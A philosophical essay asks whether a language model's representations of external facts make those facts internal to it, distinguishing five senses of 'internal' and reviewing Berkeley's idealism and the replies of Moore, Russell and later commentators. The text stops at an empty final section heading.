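# Whether an AI system's representation of external facts makes those facts internal to it

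## The question, and five senses of "internal"

A thought or sentence *represents* something when it is about that thing and presents it as being a certain way. Philosophers have long asked whether representing a thing brings the thing itself into the mind. Aristotle wrote in *On the Soul* that the soul is "in a way all existing things", but he held that when someone perceives a stone, the form of the stone is in the soul and the stone itself is not. In the eighteenth century, George Berkeley argued that whatever anyone knows is in a mind. G. E. Moore and Bertrand Russell replied in the early twentieth century that people can know things that are not in any mind. The question now also arises for machines, because AI researchers routinely speak of a system's "internal representations" of the world.

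Suppose someone asks a language model where the Eiffel Tower is, and it answers that the tower is in Paris, even when the question is reworded or asked in another language. Many people would say that the model has a representation of this fact somewhere inside it. The fact itself is external, meaning that it is about the world outside the model. Whether representing the fact makes it internal to the model depends on which of at least five relevant meanings of "internal" we use.

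### What a neural network is

A language model is a neural network. Cappelen and Dever (2021) sketch how such a network works in *Making AI Intelligible*, a philosophical book about what the outputs of AI systems mean. The network is made of "neurons", small mathematical functions that take in numbers and output numbers. They are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs to the next. Each connection between two neurons has a *weight*, a number that sets how much the first neuron's output counts in the second neuron's input. Suppose two neurons in the first layer output 10 and 2. A neuron in the second layer whose connections to them have weights 0.9 and 0.1 receives 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2. Another neuron in that layer, with weights 0.1 and 0.9, receives 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. Each applies its own function to what it receives and passes the result on. The book's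 imaginary credit-scoring network has ten layers of 128 neurons, with about 150,000 connections between them. Large language models have billions of weights.

*Activations are the numbers that the neurons output for a particular input. They last only while the network processes that input, whereas the weights stay the same across inputs. A *vector* is an ordered list of numbers, and researchers usually treat a layer's activations as one. The activations of a layer with 128 neurons are then a list of 128 numbers, or a point in a 128-dimensional space. A language model first turns a text into vectors, one for each word or piece of a word. Each layer transforms these vectors in turn, and the last layer outputs a probability for every word or piece that might come next.

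The weights start out more or less random, and training adjusts them. Most of a language model's training is prediction. The training program takes a passage from a very large collection of text, feeds the beginning to the model, and compares the model's probabilities with the word that follows. If the passage runs "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and the model gave "Paris" a probability of *p*, the usual error score is −log *p*, about 2.3 when *p* is 0.1 and about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9. The program works out which small change to each weight would lower the score, makes those changes, and moves on to other passages. Developers then train the model further so that it answers questions instead of merely continuing text.

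After training, a model contains only numerical weights, with no entry reading "Eiffel Tower: Paris". Given the right question, the weights produce activations that lead to the right word. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, compares this with two ways in which people hold a belief. Someone who is asleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France, while a judgement is active as the person makes it. In a network, the weights would encode the lasting kind of state and the activations the active kind.

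Machine-learning researchers use the word "representation" in a loose sense and a strict one. In the loose, engineering sense, any form in which a model encodes data internally counts as a representation, provided the model can compute with it (Landau and Keren 2026, *The Concept of Representation in ML*). Almost any layer's activations would qualify. In the strict sense, which Chalmers adopts, a representation has to stand for something, as a pattern of activations might stand for Paris, cats or happiness. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues 2025) defines representations as components inside a system that have the function of encoding information about things outside it, and so driving appropriate behaviour. Landau and Keren stress that correlation with an outside thing is not enough in this strict sense.

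Only the strict use raises the question about the Eiffel Tower. If a representation is just a pattern of activations, then an "internal representation" is a pattern inside the model, and nobody doubts that the model contains such patterns. If the pattern also stands for something, we have to locate both the pattern and what it stands for, and in a phrase like "the model's internal representation of the tower", "internal" describes only the pattern. The two are easy to confuse. Williams and colleagues point out that researchers use "feature" sometimes for a component of the network and sometimes for what that component represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the component the *vehicle* and what it represents the *content*.

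A model could represent the parts of a fact without representing the whole fact. Chalmers observes that a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Likewise, a model could have activations that stand for the tower and for Paris without representing the tower as being in Paris. Williams and colleagues consider it an open question how networks build representations of facts out of representations of things. Cappelen and Dever also leave room for a sceptic who regards all such talk about machines as loose, like saying that a calculator "says" that 87 × 9 = 783. The question is therefore conditional. If the model does represent, in the strict sense, the tower's being in Paris, what follows about where that fact is?

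### Two conceptions of a fact

"Fact" is also ambiguous. It can mean an arrangement of things in the world, in which case the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris involves the tower, the city, and the relation of being located in. It can also mean a true proposition, where a proposition is what a sentence expresses and what people believe or doubt. "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and its French translation express the same proposition. Many philosophers take propositions to consist of concepts, and the German logician Gottlob Frege held that a fact is a true thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Facts* (2007) lists three popular views because it divides the first sense in two. Some philosophers take a fact to be a state of affairs that obtains, while others take it to be a distinct kind of entity in which objects have properties or stand in relations.

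Philosophers also disagree about whether knowing that something is so puts the knower in contact with worldly facts. According to the encyclopedia, Edmund Husserl and Russell are among those who have thought it does, while many others, from Frank Ramsey to Timothy Williamson, have thought it does not. The choice between the two conceptions affects the answer about the model.

### Five senses

Moore (1939), in *Proof of an External World*, complained that philosophers since Descartes had used "external things", "things external to us" and "things external to our minds" interchangeably, as if none of them needed explaining. Some had also confused being external to our minds with being external to our bodies. Kant, whom Moore quotes, admitted that "outside of us" carries "an unavoidable ambiguity". The word "internal" is no better off. Someone who says that the tower's being in Paris is internal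 to the model could mean any of these:

1. **Physical part:** the fact, or the things it involves, are physically part of the system.
2. **Mental:** the fact is mental in nature, as a thought or an experience is.
3. **Dependent:** the fact exists only because something represents it.
4. **Represented:** the system represents the fact, and that is all.
5. **Constituent:** the fact is a component of the state of knowing it, though it is not itself mental.

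The tower is not a *physical part* of the model. It is several thousand tonnes of iron beside the Seine, and the computers that run the model are somewhere else. Cappelen and Dever distinguish an AI system as an abstract mathematical structure, which has no location, from the chips and wires that implement it, and the tower is part of neither. Even Berkeley, who is sometimes read as putting the world inside the head, rejected this sense. In *Dialogues between Hylas and Philonous*, Hylas asks how a mind that has no size could have room for trees and houses. Philonous, who speaks for Berkeley, replies that he does not mean they exist in the mind "in the gross literal sense", as when bodies exist in a place.

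To call the fact *mental* is to make a claim about its nature. Russell (1912), in the chapter "Idealism" of *The Problems of Philosophy*, defines idealism as the doctrine that whatever exists, or at least whatever can be known to exist, is in some sense mental. An idealist would say this of the Eiffel Tower too. Chalmers notes that it is highly controversial whether AI systems have minds. If the language model has none, its weights and activations are physical parts of it but not mental, so being inside the model would not make a fact mental. Representing something may not require a mind either. Chalmers thinks it plausible that a thermostat represents the temperature as being 60 degrees.

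Moore's lecture has good examples of things that are *dependent*. He cut a four-pointed star out of white paper, looked at it steadily against a black ground, then turned his eyes to a white sheet and saw a grey star there. Nobody else could conceivably have seen that very after-image, and few people would suppose that it went on existing once Moore stopped seeing it. Pains are similar. But anyone in the room could have seen the paper star, and it could have existed with nobody looking. The tower resembles the paper star. It has stood in Paris since 1889, before anyone built a neural network, and it would still be there if the model's owners deleted the model. It would no longer be a fact that this model represents the tower as being in Paris, but that is a fact about the model. Being dependent is also different from being mental. Russell granted that the colour of his table depends on how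 his sense organs stand to the table, but denied that this put the colour in his mind.

In the *represented* sense, a fact is internal to a system if the system represents it. Ordinary phrases such as "bear someone in mind" use this sense. Russell points out that when we bear a person in mind, our minds contain a thought of the person, not the person. Berkeley similarly says that by objects existing in the mind he means "only that the mind comprehends or perceives them". If the model represents the tower's being in Paris, that fact is trivially internal to it, because "internal" here just means "represented". The same is true of anything that anyone can mention. Cappelen and Dever remark that a reader who has just met the name "Emperor Kanmu" can at once use it to talk about a Japanese ruler who lived more than a thousand years ago. The emperor is then "in" that reader's mind without having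 changed in any way.

The *constituent* sense is harder to judge. Oslo is north of Paris, and both cities are constituents of that state of affairs, yet Paris is not inside Oslo. If knowing is a relation between a knower and a fact, the fact is similarly a constituent of the state of knowing but not part of the knower. Frege and Russell argued over a closely related idea in letters of 1904, which Hay (2022) examines in *Russell Contra Sense/Reference, the 'Mont Blanc' Correspondence*. Frege wrote that Mont Blanc "with its snowfields" is not a component of the thought that Mont Blanc is more than 4,000 metres high. Russell replied that the thought is a private psychological matter, but that the mountain itself is a component of what one asserts. Otherwise, he said, we would know nothing about Mont Blanc. Most commentators conclude that, for Russell, propositions contain the things they are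 about. Hay argues instead that they contain "transparent representatives" of those things, and she finds it striking how often the usual reading rests on this one letter.

For the language model, the question is what its state of knowing includes. The tower is a constituent of that state if the state is a relation between the model and the city, but not if it consists only of weights and activations. Even as a constituent, the tower would still be in Paris and would not become mental.

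### From "represented" to the other senses

The *represented* sense causes trouble because it is so easy to grant. Someone might argue that the model represents the tower's being in Paris, that whatever a system represents is internal to it, and that the tower's being in Paris is therefore internal to the model. If "internal" means *represented* throughout, the argument is sound, but its conclusion only restates the first premise. If "internal" means *mental* or *dependent* in the conclusion, it must mean the same in the second premise, which is then a large claim about the world that needs its own support. Accepting the second premise in the *represented* sense and then drawing the conclusion in one of the other senses is an equivocation.

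The cases above show that the support is not automatic. A reader can think about Emperor Kanmu without Kanmu being physically part of the reader. If Chalmers's thermostat represents the temperature, that does not make the temperature mental. Moore saw the paper star, and the star could have existed unseen. Frege thought that people can think about Mont Blanc although the mountain is not a component of their thought, and while he may have been wrong, he did not contradict himself. These cases do not rule out an argument linking one sense of "internal" to another, and Berkeley believed that he had one. His character Philonous says that things perceived by the senses are ideas, and that ideas cannot exist outside a mind. Russell thought that Berkeley had confused the act of apprehending a thing with the thing apprehended.

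## Berkeley's arguments that whatever is known is in a mind

The Irish philosopher George Berkeley (1685–1753) published his main arguments in *A Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710; the *Principles*) and restated them in *Three Dialogues Between Hylas and Philonous* (1713). He used the word "idea" for colours, smells, feelings, memories and anything else that a mind is directly aware of. On his account, an apple is a colour, taste, smell, shape and firmness that people have noticed going together and have given a single name.

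Berkeley meant by existing "in the mind" being perceived by it, which is close to the *represented* sense of "internal". But he added that for an idea to exist is for some mind to perceive it, which makes ideas *dependent* as well, like Moore's grey star. Few people would object to this account of after-images, but Berkeley had to show that it is also true of apples, houses and trees.

### The argument from perception

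In section 4 of the *Principles*, Berkeley remarks on how strangely widespread the belief is that houses, mountains and rivers exist whether or not anyone perceives them. He thinks that the belief contradicts itself, for this reason:

1. Sensible things, such as houses and mountains, are things that we perceive by sense.
2. We perceive nothing but our own ideas or sensations.
3. So sensible things are ideas, or combinations of ideas.
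4. No idea, and no combination of ideas, can exist without a mind that perceives it.
5. So no sensible thing can exist without a mind that perceives it.

The argument is valid if "perceive" means the same thing in the first two premises. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *George Berkeley*, Berkeley's main opponents, Descartes and Locke, had an obvious reply: we perceive houses mediately, by immediately perceiving the ideas that represent them. If the first premise is about mediate perception and the second is about immediate perception, it does not follow that houses are ideas. Similarly, someone who watches a football match on television sees the match by seeing patterns of light on a screen, but the match does not consist of patterns of light.

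One of Berkeley's answers is in the *Dialogues*, where Philonous gets Hylas to agree that "sensible things" are only those that the senses perceive immediately. Someone reading a book, for example, immediately perceives the letters, which then suggest God or virtue to the mind. This definition makes the term unambiguous, but houses and mountains are then no longer obviously sensible things.

In the *Principles*, Berkeley instead asks how an idea could represent a material house. He assumes that it would have to resemble the house, and objects that "an idea can be like nothing but an idea". If we can perceive the house itself, it is an idea, and if we cannot, a visible colour would have to resemble something invisible. According to the encyclopedia, Berkeley comes closest to defending this principle in his notebooks, where he observes that nobody can call two things alike before comparing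 them. Since the mind can compare only its own ideas, it could never check an idea against a material house. This gives us reason to doubt that we could confirm the resemblance, but the resemblance might still exist. Representation may not need resemblance either, since the word "mountain" represents a mountain without looking like one.

A materialist (here, anyone who believes in mind-independent things) could say that ideas represent houses because houses cause those ideas. Berkeley replied that materialists admitted they could not explain how a body acts on a mind. This was a fair point against Descartes and Locke, who took minds and bodies to be very different kinds of thing. It has less force against someone who regards perception as a physical process.

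The premise that we perceive only ideas also needs support. In the *Dialogues*, Philonous argues that intense heat is a pain, and that pains exist only in minds. He also argues that the same water can feel cold to a hot hand and warm to a cold one, though it cannot be both. But Berkeley conceded in the *Principles* that such variation shows mainly that the senses do not tell us which colour or size is the true one. The premise rests on a stronger claim, which Berkeley stated in the 1710 edition, that "In truth the object and the sensation are the same thing". Hylas tries to distinguish the two and gives up, but Moore and Russell later defended the distinction.

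### What Berkeley does not conclude

Berkeley concludes that a sensible thing needs some mind to perceive it, though not necessarily yours or mine. He foresaw the objection that, on his view, the furniture disappears whenever people shut their eyes and comes back when they open them. He replied that when he denied that bodies exist outside the mind, he meant "all minds whatsoever", not "this or that particular mind". Another spirit may perceive the furniture when we do not, and in the *Dialogues* this spirit is God. Berkeley thought he had independent evidence for God's role. He could not choose what he saw when he opened his eyes in daylight, so he concluded that some other will produced it.

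Berkeley accepted that tables and mountains exist. Grayling, in *Berkeley's Argument for Immaterialism*, explains that Berkeley rejected matter, a supposed undetectable support underlying the qualities of things. In Grayling's summary, Berkeley held that the physical world is independent of finite minds, individually and collectively, but not of Mind.

Berkeley says in one place that his table exists when he is out of his study because he might perceive it if he went back in. But if a thing exists only when someone actually perceives it, the possibility of perceiving the table is not enough. God's perceiving it would solve this problem, except that Berkeley's God has no sensations and so cannot have ideas quite like ours. The encyclopedia, drawing on the Berkeley scholar Kenneth Winkler, suggests that a tree exists at a given time if God has an idea of it that goes with his intention that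 anyone suitably placed will perceive a tree.

If Berkeley were right, the Eiffel Tower would be mental and would depend on God's perceiving it. It would still not depend on any particular tourist who sees it, or on a language model that represents it as being in Paris. If the model's owners deleted it, God would still perceive the tower. So even Berkeley's idealism does not imply that a fact depends on each thing that represents it.

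### The master argument

The argument from perception applies only to what we perceive by sense. Berkeley's other argument is about what we can conceive. He was so confident of it that he offered to "put the whole upon this issue": if his opponent could even conceive it possible for a sensible thing to exist outside the mind, he would grant that it did. According to *The Worst Argument in the World* (2017), a partial defence of Berkeley, that confidence is why the philosopher Andre Gallois named it the "master argument".

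Hylas thinks the challenge is easy. He says that he is at that moment conceiving a tree or house that exists by itself, with no mind perceiving it. Philonous asks whether he can see a thing that is unseen, and Hylas admits that he cannot. Philonous then applies the same reasoning to conceiving:

1. Suppose that Hylas conceives a tree that no mind conceives.
2. If Hylas conceives the tree, then some mind conceives it.
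3. Whatever a mind conceives is in that mind.
4. So the tree is in a mind.
5. So Hylas has not conceived a tree existing outside every mind, and nobody could do so for any sensible thing.

In the *Principles*, Berkeley discusses people who claim to imagine trees in a park or books in a closet with nobody there. He says they are forming ideas of trees and books and leaving out the idea of an observer. They forget that they themselves are thinking of the trees and books the whole time.

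Scholars disagree about what Berkeley wanted to infer from this. Holden (2019) argues in *Berkeley on Inconceivability and Impossibility* that Berkeley did not think that what we cannot conceive must be impossible. Kearns (2021) notes in *The Bishop's Church* that some interpreters see the argument only as a reply to materialists who say that mind-independent things are conceivable and therefore possible. On either reading, Berkeley needs the claim that nobody can conceive of a tree existing outside every mind.

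The logician A. N. Prior argued in 1955 that Berkeley had run together two different claims. They are easier to separate in symbols. Let *x* range over trees, and let C*x* mean that someone conceives *x*. The symbol ∃*x* means "there is an *x* such that", ¬ means "not", and ∧ means "and". A C in front of brackets means "I conceive that". The two claims are:

- C(∃*x* ¬C*x*): I conceive that there is a tree that nobody conceives.
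- ∃*x*(C*x* ∧ ¬C*x*): there is a tree that someone conceives and that nobody conceives.

Hylas needs to claim only that he conceives that there is a tree nobody conceives. In this claim, "there is a tree" and "nobody conceives it" are both parts of what he conceives. Philonous instead treats both as claims about the world, which gives him the claim that there is a tree that someone conceives and that nobody conceives. This is a contradiction for the same reason that nobody can ride a horse that nobody rides.

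We cannot simply move "there is a tree" outside the brackets, because people can think that something of a certain kind exists without having a particular one in mind. Heylen (2023), in *Confusion in the Bishop's Church*, gives the example of life on Europa, one of Jupiter's moons. If there is life there, someone can correctly think so without thinking of any particular organism as living there.

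"Nobody conceives it" must also stay within the scope of what Hylas conceives. Suppose he does have a particular tree, *t*, in mind. He conceives that nobody conceives *t*, so C(¬C*t*) is true. Since he is thinking of the tree, C*t* is also true. It follows only that what he conceives is false while he conceives it, which is possible because people can conceive of things being other than they are.

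Philonous originally challenged Hylas to conceive it *possible* for a sensible thing to exist outside the mind, and Hylas can do that without conceiving anything false. Kearns credits Zoltán Gendler Szabó with noticing that the word "possible" soon drops out of the conversation. Hylas can agree that someone is conceiving the tree (C*t*) and still maintain that it could have existed with nobody conceiving it (◊¬C*t*, where ◊ means "it is possible that"), just as a woman who is sitting down could have been standing. Philonous has established only that the tree cannot be both conceived and unconceived at once, ¬◊(C*t* ∧ ¬C*t*). To show that it could not exist unconceived, he would need ¬◊¬C*t*, which does not follow.

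The encyclopedia cites a similar diagnosis by George Pitcher, who said that Berkeley confused what we conceive *with* and what we conceive *of*. We need a thought to conceive of a solitary tree, but the thought is not part of the scene we conceive of.

Wreen (2024), in *Berkeley's Master Argument*, points out that the reasoning is not specific to trees or material objects. The same steps would prove that no number exists unless someone conceives it, although there are infinitely many numbers and people will only ever think of finitely many. Berkeley could answer that God thinks of the rest, but that answer doesn't help with another of Wreen's parallels. By Berkeley's reasoning, you cannot conceive of a person of whom *you* never think, since you are thinking of that person when you try, and so nobody else could exist without your thinking of them. Berkeley could not have accepted this result,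 because he believed in other people and in a God who perceives things that Berkeley does not.

The premise that whatever a mind conceives is in that mind is also ambiguous. Hylas grants it "without question", and he is right to if "in" means *represented* by the mind, but Berkeley's conclusion follows only if it means *dependent* on the mind.

### A charitable reading

Kearns thinks the master argument contains a better argument, which resembles a puzzle that Alonzo Church and Frederic Fitch discovered in the twentieth century. They showed that if every truth *can* be known, then every truth *is* known. Suppose some truth *p* is unknown. Then "*p*, and nobody knows that *p*" is also true. But nobody could know this second truth, because anyone who did would know *p*, and then it would be false that nobody knows *p*.

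To build the parallel, Kearns says that people "distinctly" conceive that something is so when they conceive it and it is true. He considers the principle that if a sensible thing has or lacks some thinkable quality, it is possible for some mind to distinctly conceive that it has or lacks that quality. Now suppose that nobody conceives the tree *t*. By the principle, it is possible for someone to distinctly conceive that nobody conceives *t*. But that person would be conceiving something about *t*, so their conception would be false and therefore not distinct. So the principle rules out sensible things that nobody conceives.

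This version is valid, and it does not assume that we perceive only ideas. It forces materialists to give up either the view that some sensible things go unconceived or the view that every thinkable truth about sensible things is open to some possible mind. Kearns admits that Berkeley has not shown which they should give up, but warns that rejecting the second merely so that trees can exist unconceived begs the question.

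Heylen offers a separate reason for rejecting the principle. On the reading that Berkeley needs, it implies that if something has a quality, and it is possible to conceive truly that *something* has it, then there is a *particular* thing that someone could conceive to have it. This blurs the distinction that Prior accused Berkeley of blurring. Heylen suggests that the implication may fail for living things in a region of space and time with no connection to ours.

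We also seem to lose very little by giving up the principle. Nobody can truthfully say aloud "nobody is speaking", yet there are moments of silence. In the same way, "nobody is thinking of this tree" may be true of many trees, although nobody can think it truly of any one of them. We can still think about their heights and species. And if we keep the principle, we learn only that someone conceives every sensible thing. An all-knowing God could think of every tree without the trees existing *because* he thinks of them.

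### Stove's "worst argument in the world"

In 1985 the Australian philosopher David Stove held a competition to find the worst argument in the world. Franklin (2002), in *Stove's Discovery of the Worst Argument in the World*, reports that half the marks were for how bad the argument was and half for how many philosophers had endorsed it. Stove awarded the prize to himself for the argument that we can know things only as they are related to us, or only under our own forms of perception and understanding, and so cannot know them as they are in themselves.

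Stove called Berkeley's version "the Gem": you cannot have a mind-independent tree in mind without having it in mind, and therefore you cannot have a mind-independent tree in mind at all. The argument draws a sweeping conclusion from a trivially true premise, though the 2017 defence of the master argument ranks it "more like third or fourth" worst. Berkeley would not have accepted Stove's general conclusion, since he was trying to refute sceptics and did not believe in unknowable things behind the ones we perceive. But like the others Stove criticises, he moves from the fact that we always use our minds to think of things to a conclusion about what we can think of.

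Stove's parody argues that we can eat oysters only when they meet the physiological and chemical conditions for being eaten, so we cannot eat oysters "as they are in themselves". But meeting those conditions is just how people come to eat oysters. Franklin finds the same pattern in several kinds of relativism, including the claim that we can speak of things only through language and so never speak of things as they are. One can easily construct a version about neural networks and their vectors.

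Franklin explains the mistake with a pocket calculator. When someone enters 2 + 2, the wiring causes it to show 4. But the designers arranged the wiring to follow the laws of arithmetic, so a full explanation also includes the fact that 2 + 2 is 4. If a faulty calculator showed 5, the wiring alone would explain the error. Franklin is answering sociologists of science who argue that because social causes act on scientists' brains, those causes fully explain what scientists believe. The example shows that an answer can be produced entirely by an inner mechanism and still depend on a fact outside it, but it does not show that brains, or any other machines, actually track the facts.

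### What remains of the problem

Franklin does not think that every argument for idealism or scepticism is a Gem, so exposing the Gem does not refute them all. Stove accused Immanuel Kant of a few small Gems, but Franklin points out that Kant's main arguments are of other kinds. Kant argued from antinomies (pairs of apparently good proofs of opposite conclusions), from what must be true for experience to be possible, and from how people construct figures in geometry and count. The classical sceptics also had a serious argument that is not a Gem, which is that nothing in our experience distinguishes true appearances from false ones.

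It also leaves open how we get from what is inside our heads to knowledge of what is outside them. In one of the three approaches Franklin describes, Wittgenstein and Stove denied that we are ever "inside" and held that we are in direct contact with the world, as thermostats are. Calling this contact "direct" does not explain it, and Franklin objects that perceptual experience depends on what is inside the head, so the problem arises "whether the head is human or robotic" and whether its contents are mental or electronic.

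Another approach, like Descartes's, relies on God. Franklin illustrates it with Richard Taylor's example of a train passenger who sees stones on a hillside that spell out a welcome to Wales. If the passenger thinks the stones rolled into place by accident, they give him no reason to believe the train is entering Wales. Taylor argued that our senses likewise give us no reason to believe anything about the world unless someone made them to inform us about it. Few philosophers now accept this argument.

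The most moderate approach is to infer that the external world exists because it best explains our experience, much as we infer that atoms exist because they best explain the jittering of tiny particles in water. Franklin worries that philosophers understand this kind of inference too poorly to say exactly why physical objects explain our experience better than Berkeley's God does.

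## The act of knowing and the object known

Late in the first of Berkeley's *Dialogues*, Hylas thinks he went wrong by failing to distinguish a sensation from its object. The sensation is an act of the mind, and the object is what the mind perceives. The red and yellow are on the tulip, he says, but the act of perceiving them "is in me only, and not in the Tulip". Philonous talks him out of this within a couple of pages. In the early twentieth century, Moore and Russell revived the distinction and based their case against idealism on it.

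### Moore's target

In *The Refutation of Idealism*, Moore (1903) attacked the principle that *esse* is *percipi* ("to be is to be perceived"). He took "perceived" to cover thought as well as sensation, so the principle amounts to the claim that whatever exists is experienced by someone. His main opponents were the British idealists of his day. One of them, A. E. Taylor, had written in 1902 that only presence as an inseparable aspect of someone's experience can make a fact real.

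Moore thought that every argument for idealism relied on *esse* is *percipi*, though he admitted that he could not prove this, and he wanted to refute that one premise. If it is false, those arguments give us no reason to believe idealism, but idealism may still be true. Moore did not try to show that idealism is false. He wrote that reality might be spiritual for all he knew, and that he devoutly hoped it was.

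The principle would be trivial if "exists" and "is experienced" were synonyms, or if being experienced were part of what people mean by "real". To be important, it has to link two different properties, like the claim that whatever is green is also sweet. Moore conceded that he could not directly refute such a claim. But he did not find it self-evident, and he doubted that anyone would believe it after seeing how different the two properties are. He suspected that idealists believed it because they had overlooked the difference. If yellow and the sensation of yellow are the same thing, yellow cannot exist without the sensation.

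### Blue and the sensation of blue

To show that yellow is not the sensation of yellow, or blue the sensation of blue, Moore asked what a sensation is. His argument runs as follows:

1. A sensation of blue and a sensation of green are both sensations, so they have something in common. Moore calls this *consciousness*.
2. They also differ in some respect. Moore calls what they differ in the *object*, which is blue in one case and green in the other.
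3. Consciousness occurs in both sensations and blue in only one, so consciousness is not blue.
4. A sensation of blue therefore includes two elements, consciousness and blue.
5. Anyone who says that blue is the sensation of blue is identifying a part with the whole. Anyone who says that blue is the consciousness is identifying one part with the other part.
6. So "blue exists" does not mean the same as "the sensation of blue exists", and there is no contradiction in supposing that blue exists when nobody senses it.

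The fourth step is open to doubt. Red and blue have something in common, since both are colours, but we cannot split red into an element of colour and a remainder. Two sensations might likewise both be sensations without sharing a separate element. However, Moore may need only the point that describing something as blue does not yet describe it as anyone's experience.

Moore said he believed that blue sometimes exists without a sensation of it, but his argument shows only that this belief is not self-contradictory. It might still be true that blue never occurs unless someone senses it.

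### The blue bead

Many idealists would have protested that they already distinguished a sensation from its object. They called blue the "content" of the sensation. Moore took "content" to mean a quality or ingredient of a thing, whereas later philosophers usually mean the way a representation presents its object. He compared the sensation of blue to a blue bead and a blue beard. The bead is made of glass and the beard of hair, and both are blue. On the idealists' view, the sensation is likewise made of consciousness and is blue.

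Moore thought that this left out what makes a sensation of blue a sensation *of* blue. A bead has the colour blue without being aware of it. If consciousness had blue only as the bead does, it would be blue without being aware of blue. Moore could not tell by introspection whether his awareness was blue, and he allowed that it might be, but he was certain that it was *of* blue. He held that the relation of awareness to its object is unique, unlike that of a thing to its qualities or of one part to another, and that it is what we always mean by "knowing".

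If Moore was right, philosophers need not explain how people get outside the circle of their own ideas, because "merely to have a sensation is already to be outside that circle." He added that idealists could not consistently deny this, since they believed in other people, whose minds continue to exist when the idealists are not thinking of them. If everything an idealist seems to be aware of were only a quality of his own awareness, he would never be aware of anything, including other people, himself, and the supposed fact that reality is spiritual.

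Moore then claimed more than his analysis supported. He said that the object of awareness is exactly what it would be if nobody were aware of it, and that he was as directly aware of material things as of his own sensations. But something can be distinct from the awareness of it and still depend on that awareness. Moore's grey star, for instance, was distinct from his seeing it but presumably lasted no longer than the seeing did.

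### Russell's diagnosis

Russell's 1912 chapter *Idealism* attributes Berkeley's mistake to the word "idea". When someone looks at a table, there is the colour that they see and there is their seeing of it. Berkeley could have called either one an idea, which makes it easy to argue like this:

1. Ideas are in the mind.
2. Whatever we immediately apprehend is an idea.
3. So whatever we immediately apprehend is in the mind.

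The first premise is obvious if ideas are acts of apprehending, and the second if they are the things apprehended. But the argument works only if "idea" means the same thing in both, and if it means the things apprehended, the first premise assumes what Berkeley was supposed to prove. Russell thought Berkeley had switched meanings without noticing, which would explain how a competent philosopher could make such a simple mistake.

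The phrase "in the mind" also changes its meaning. Russell mentions a man who says that some business he had to arrange went clean out of his mind. The man means that a thought of the business was in his mind and then left it, not that the business itself was ever there. By the same reasoning, Berkeley was entitled to say that when we know a tree, a thought of the tree must be in our minds, but not that the tree itself must be.

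Russell then presents a dilemma for the claim that the things we know must be in the mind. If this means only that the mind apprehends them, which is the *represented* sense of "internal", the claim is "a mere tautology", and a thing may be in the mind without being mental. If it means that the things we know are mental, it is "unduly limiting the mind's power of knowing". Russell held that the main characteristic of a mind is its ability to be acquainted with things other than itself.

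An idealist could object that this begs the question, because the two sides disagree about whether minds can know non-mental things. The second half of the dilemma is weak as an independent argument for realism. But Berkeley claimed to have a reason for limiting knowledge to mental things, and Russell argues that this reason persuades us only while we read it as the tautology.

Russell conceded to Berkeley that *sense-data*, his term for the colours, sounds, smells and so on that we are immediately aware of, would not exist if nobody were perceiving. But he denied that this dependence makes them mental. Berkeley's examples show only that the colour someone sees depends on the table, the light, the eye and the eye's position. These are all physical, and what they jointly produce need not be mental, any more than a person's shadow is. To conclude that the colour is mental, Berkeley needed the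 general principle that being known makes a thing mental, which facts about eyes cannot establish.

The concession is still a problem for a realist. If the colour we see stops existing when we look away, then seeing it does not yet make us aware of the table, which stays in the room. Russell accepted this. He compared the relation between sense-data and physical objects to that between a catalogue and the things in it, and he thought that we have to infer the objects, whereas Moore had claimed in 1903 to be directly aware of them.

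*Idealism* also discusses a saying that can seem to support Berkeley, "we cannot know that anything exists which we do not know". Russell replies that "know" has two meanings, which French separates as *savoir* (knowing that something is so) and *connaître* (being acquainted with a thing). Once these are separated, the saying means that nobody can truly judge that a thing exists without being acquainted with it. But Russell correctly judged that there was an Emperor of China without having met him. Other people had met the emperor, but that does not save the claim, because on this principle Russell could not have known that they had. He knew of the emperor "by description", meaning that he inferred from things he was acquainted with that someone fitted the description.

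### Passivity and pain

Philonous had two replies to Hylas, and both are also objections to Moore and Russell. For the first, he gets Hylas to agree that a perception containing no act of the mind could exist in an unthinking thing. They also agree that the mind is active when it wills something. A man is active when he picks a flower and holds it to his nose, and when he draws in a breath. But neither of these is smelling, or he would smell something every time he breathed in that way. The smell comes afterwards, whether he wants it or not. He can also choose to open his eyes, but he cannot choose to see white when he looks at the flower. Philonous concludes that the perception of colour contains no act and so, by Hylas's own admission, could exist in something that perceives nothing, which is absurd.

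The argument works against Hylas because he has let "act" mean something the mind does at will. Moore and Russell use "act" to mean an event or state of being aware, which people can be in without choosing it. Someone hit by a ball may have done nothing, but being hit is still different from the ball. If Hylas had said "awareness" instead of "act", he could have agreed that he was passive and still distinguished the awareness from its object. Whether a neural network, which wills nothing, has acts in Moore and Russell's sense is a separate question.

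Pain is a harder case for the distinction between act and object. Philonous says that anyone who divides every perception into an act and an object must do the same with pain, and the object should then be able to exist in something that feels nothing, but nobody believes in unfelt pains. Earlier, he uses pain to show that heat is in the mind. Hylas suggests that the pain of a fire is separate from the heat and caused by it. Philonous asks whether Hylas feels one sensation or two when his hand is near the fire. Hylas says one, so he has to agree that the intense heat and the pain are the same thing.

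A realist can accept that pains exist only when someone feels them. Moore held that awareness is always *of* something, and he counted his own experiences among the things he was aware of, so he already accepted some mental objects. Philonous needs to show that colours and shapes, like pains, exist only when perceived. He tries to do this gradually by claiming that gentle warmth is a pleasure, but Hylas replies that it is more like the absence of both pleasure and pain. Philonous later says that an indifferent sensation is as truly a sensation as a pleasant or painful one. That is true, but they are arguing about whether a colour is a sensation or the object of one.

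The fact that Hylas feels only one thing when his hand is near the fire also settles little, because people often fail to notice that an experience has more than one component. In *The Analysis of Mind*, Russell (1921) recalls being with a friend when a tyre burst. The friend thought it was a pistol shot and insisted he had seen the flash. He could not separate what he had seen from what he had inferred, though the two were different.

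### Sensing bluely

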